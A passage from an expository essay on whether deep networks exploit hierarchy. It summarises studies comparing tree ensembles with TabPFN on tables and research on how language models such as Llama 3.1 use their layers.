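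Tables of measurements, such as patients' ages and blood pressures, have no obvious hierarchy, and for years deep networks had no advantage on them. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared methods on 45 datasets and found that combinations of decision trees still beat deep networks on tables with around 10,000 rows. These trees are sequences of yes-or-no questions, unrelated to the trees that generate data. The result did not count against either claim, because if deep learning benefits from hierarchy, it should lose its advantage where there is none.

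That changed in January 2025, when Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, outperformed the best tree-based methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. Deep networks can therefore outperform tree-based methods on data without an obvious hierarchy. The advantage seems to come from the advance training, which teaches the network how to make predictions from a new table.

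### How much depth language models use

Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total and passes the sum to the next block. If a language model undid a hierarchy one level per block, later blocks should build on the results of earlier ones, and harder problems should need more blocks.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found little sign that Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 80 blocks, uses its depth to build on intermediate results. The blocks in the second half changed the running total much less than those in the first. Skipping a second-half block affected the prediction of the current token but had almost no effect on later tokens, so these blocks appear to refine a single prediction rather than compute results for reuse. The model did not rely more on later blocks for harder mathematics problems or questions with more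 reasoning steps. A comparison of two Qwen models of different sizes suggested that the larger one spreads the same computation over more blocks.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, reached a similar conclusion from how loss depends on depth. They fitted a formula to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models and estimated that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as 1/depth^(1.2 ± 0.3). In the smaller model Pythia-410m, the middle layers updated 99.6 per cent of tokens by similar small amounts. They argue that most layers make similar corrections whose errors partly cancel, as in an average of many measurements, and that few layers build new features from old ones.

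Adding layers brings diminishing returns. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that 18 layers of a 32-layer model did substantial nonlinear work and the other 14 contributed little, while all 12 layers of a 12-layer model did substantial work. The deeper model still performed better overall. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same pattern in 26 versions of models trained on proteins.

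These measurements are evidence against the idea that a network undoes one level of the hierarchy per layer, but not against a hierarchy in text, because a tree needs few levels. With two children per node, the tree for a 1,000-token passage has only ten levels. Mei's network for belief propagation uses about two nonlinear layers per level, or 20 in all, which would leave most of an 80-block model available for other computation.

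They also do not show that a shallow model would do as well. Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 language models, deeper ones generally scored better, even after allowing for other measures of size. Averaging over many similar layers also uses depth, though not in the way the hierarchical argument describes.

Some measures make language models look shallower than they are. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how similar the running totals at different layers are and converted the result into a number of distinct states. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, this number was between 1.15 and 2.30. But because each total includes all earlier ones, a network of L layers scores 2L/(L + 1) even if every layer adds something completely new, which is 1.94 for 32 layers. Fifteen of the 16 models scored 20 to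 44 per cent below the value this formula gives for their depth, largely because their layers make correlated changes. Gahtan and colleagues warn that a low score does not mean that the layers are unused.

The finding that harder problems use no more depth may also depend on the test. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short family stories and asked how two of the characters are related. The model had to combine a chain of two to ten relationships and answer in a single word, without writing out intermediate steps. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, a plausible answer emerged several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. After additional training on the task, models used more layers to combine information from longer chains, and the effect was strongest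 when the training did not have to preserve their general language ability.
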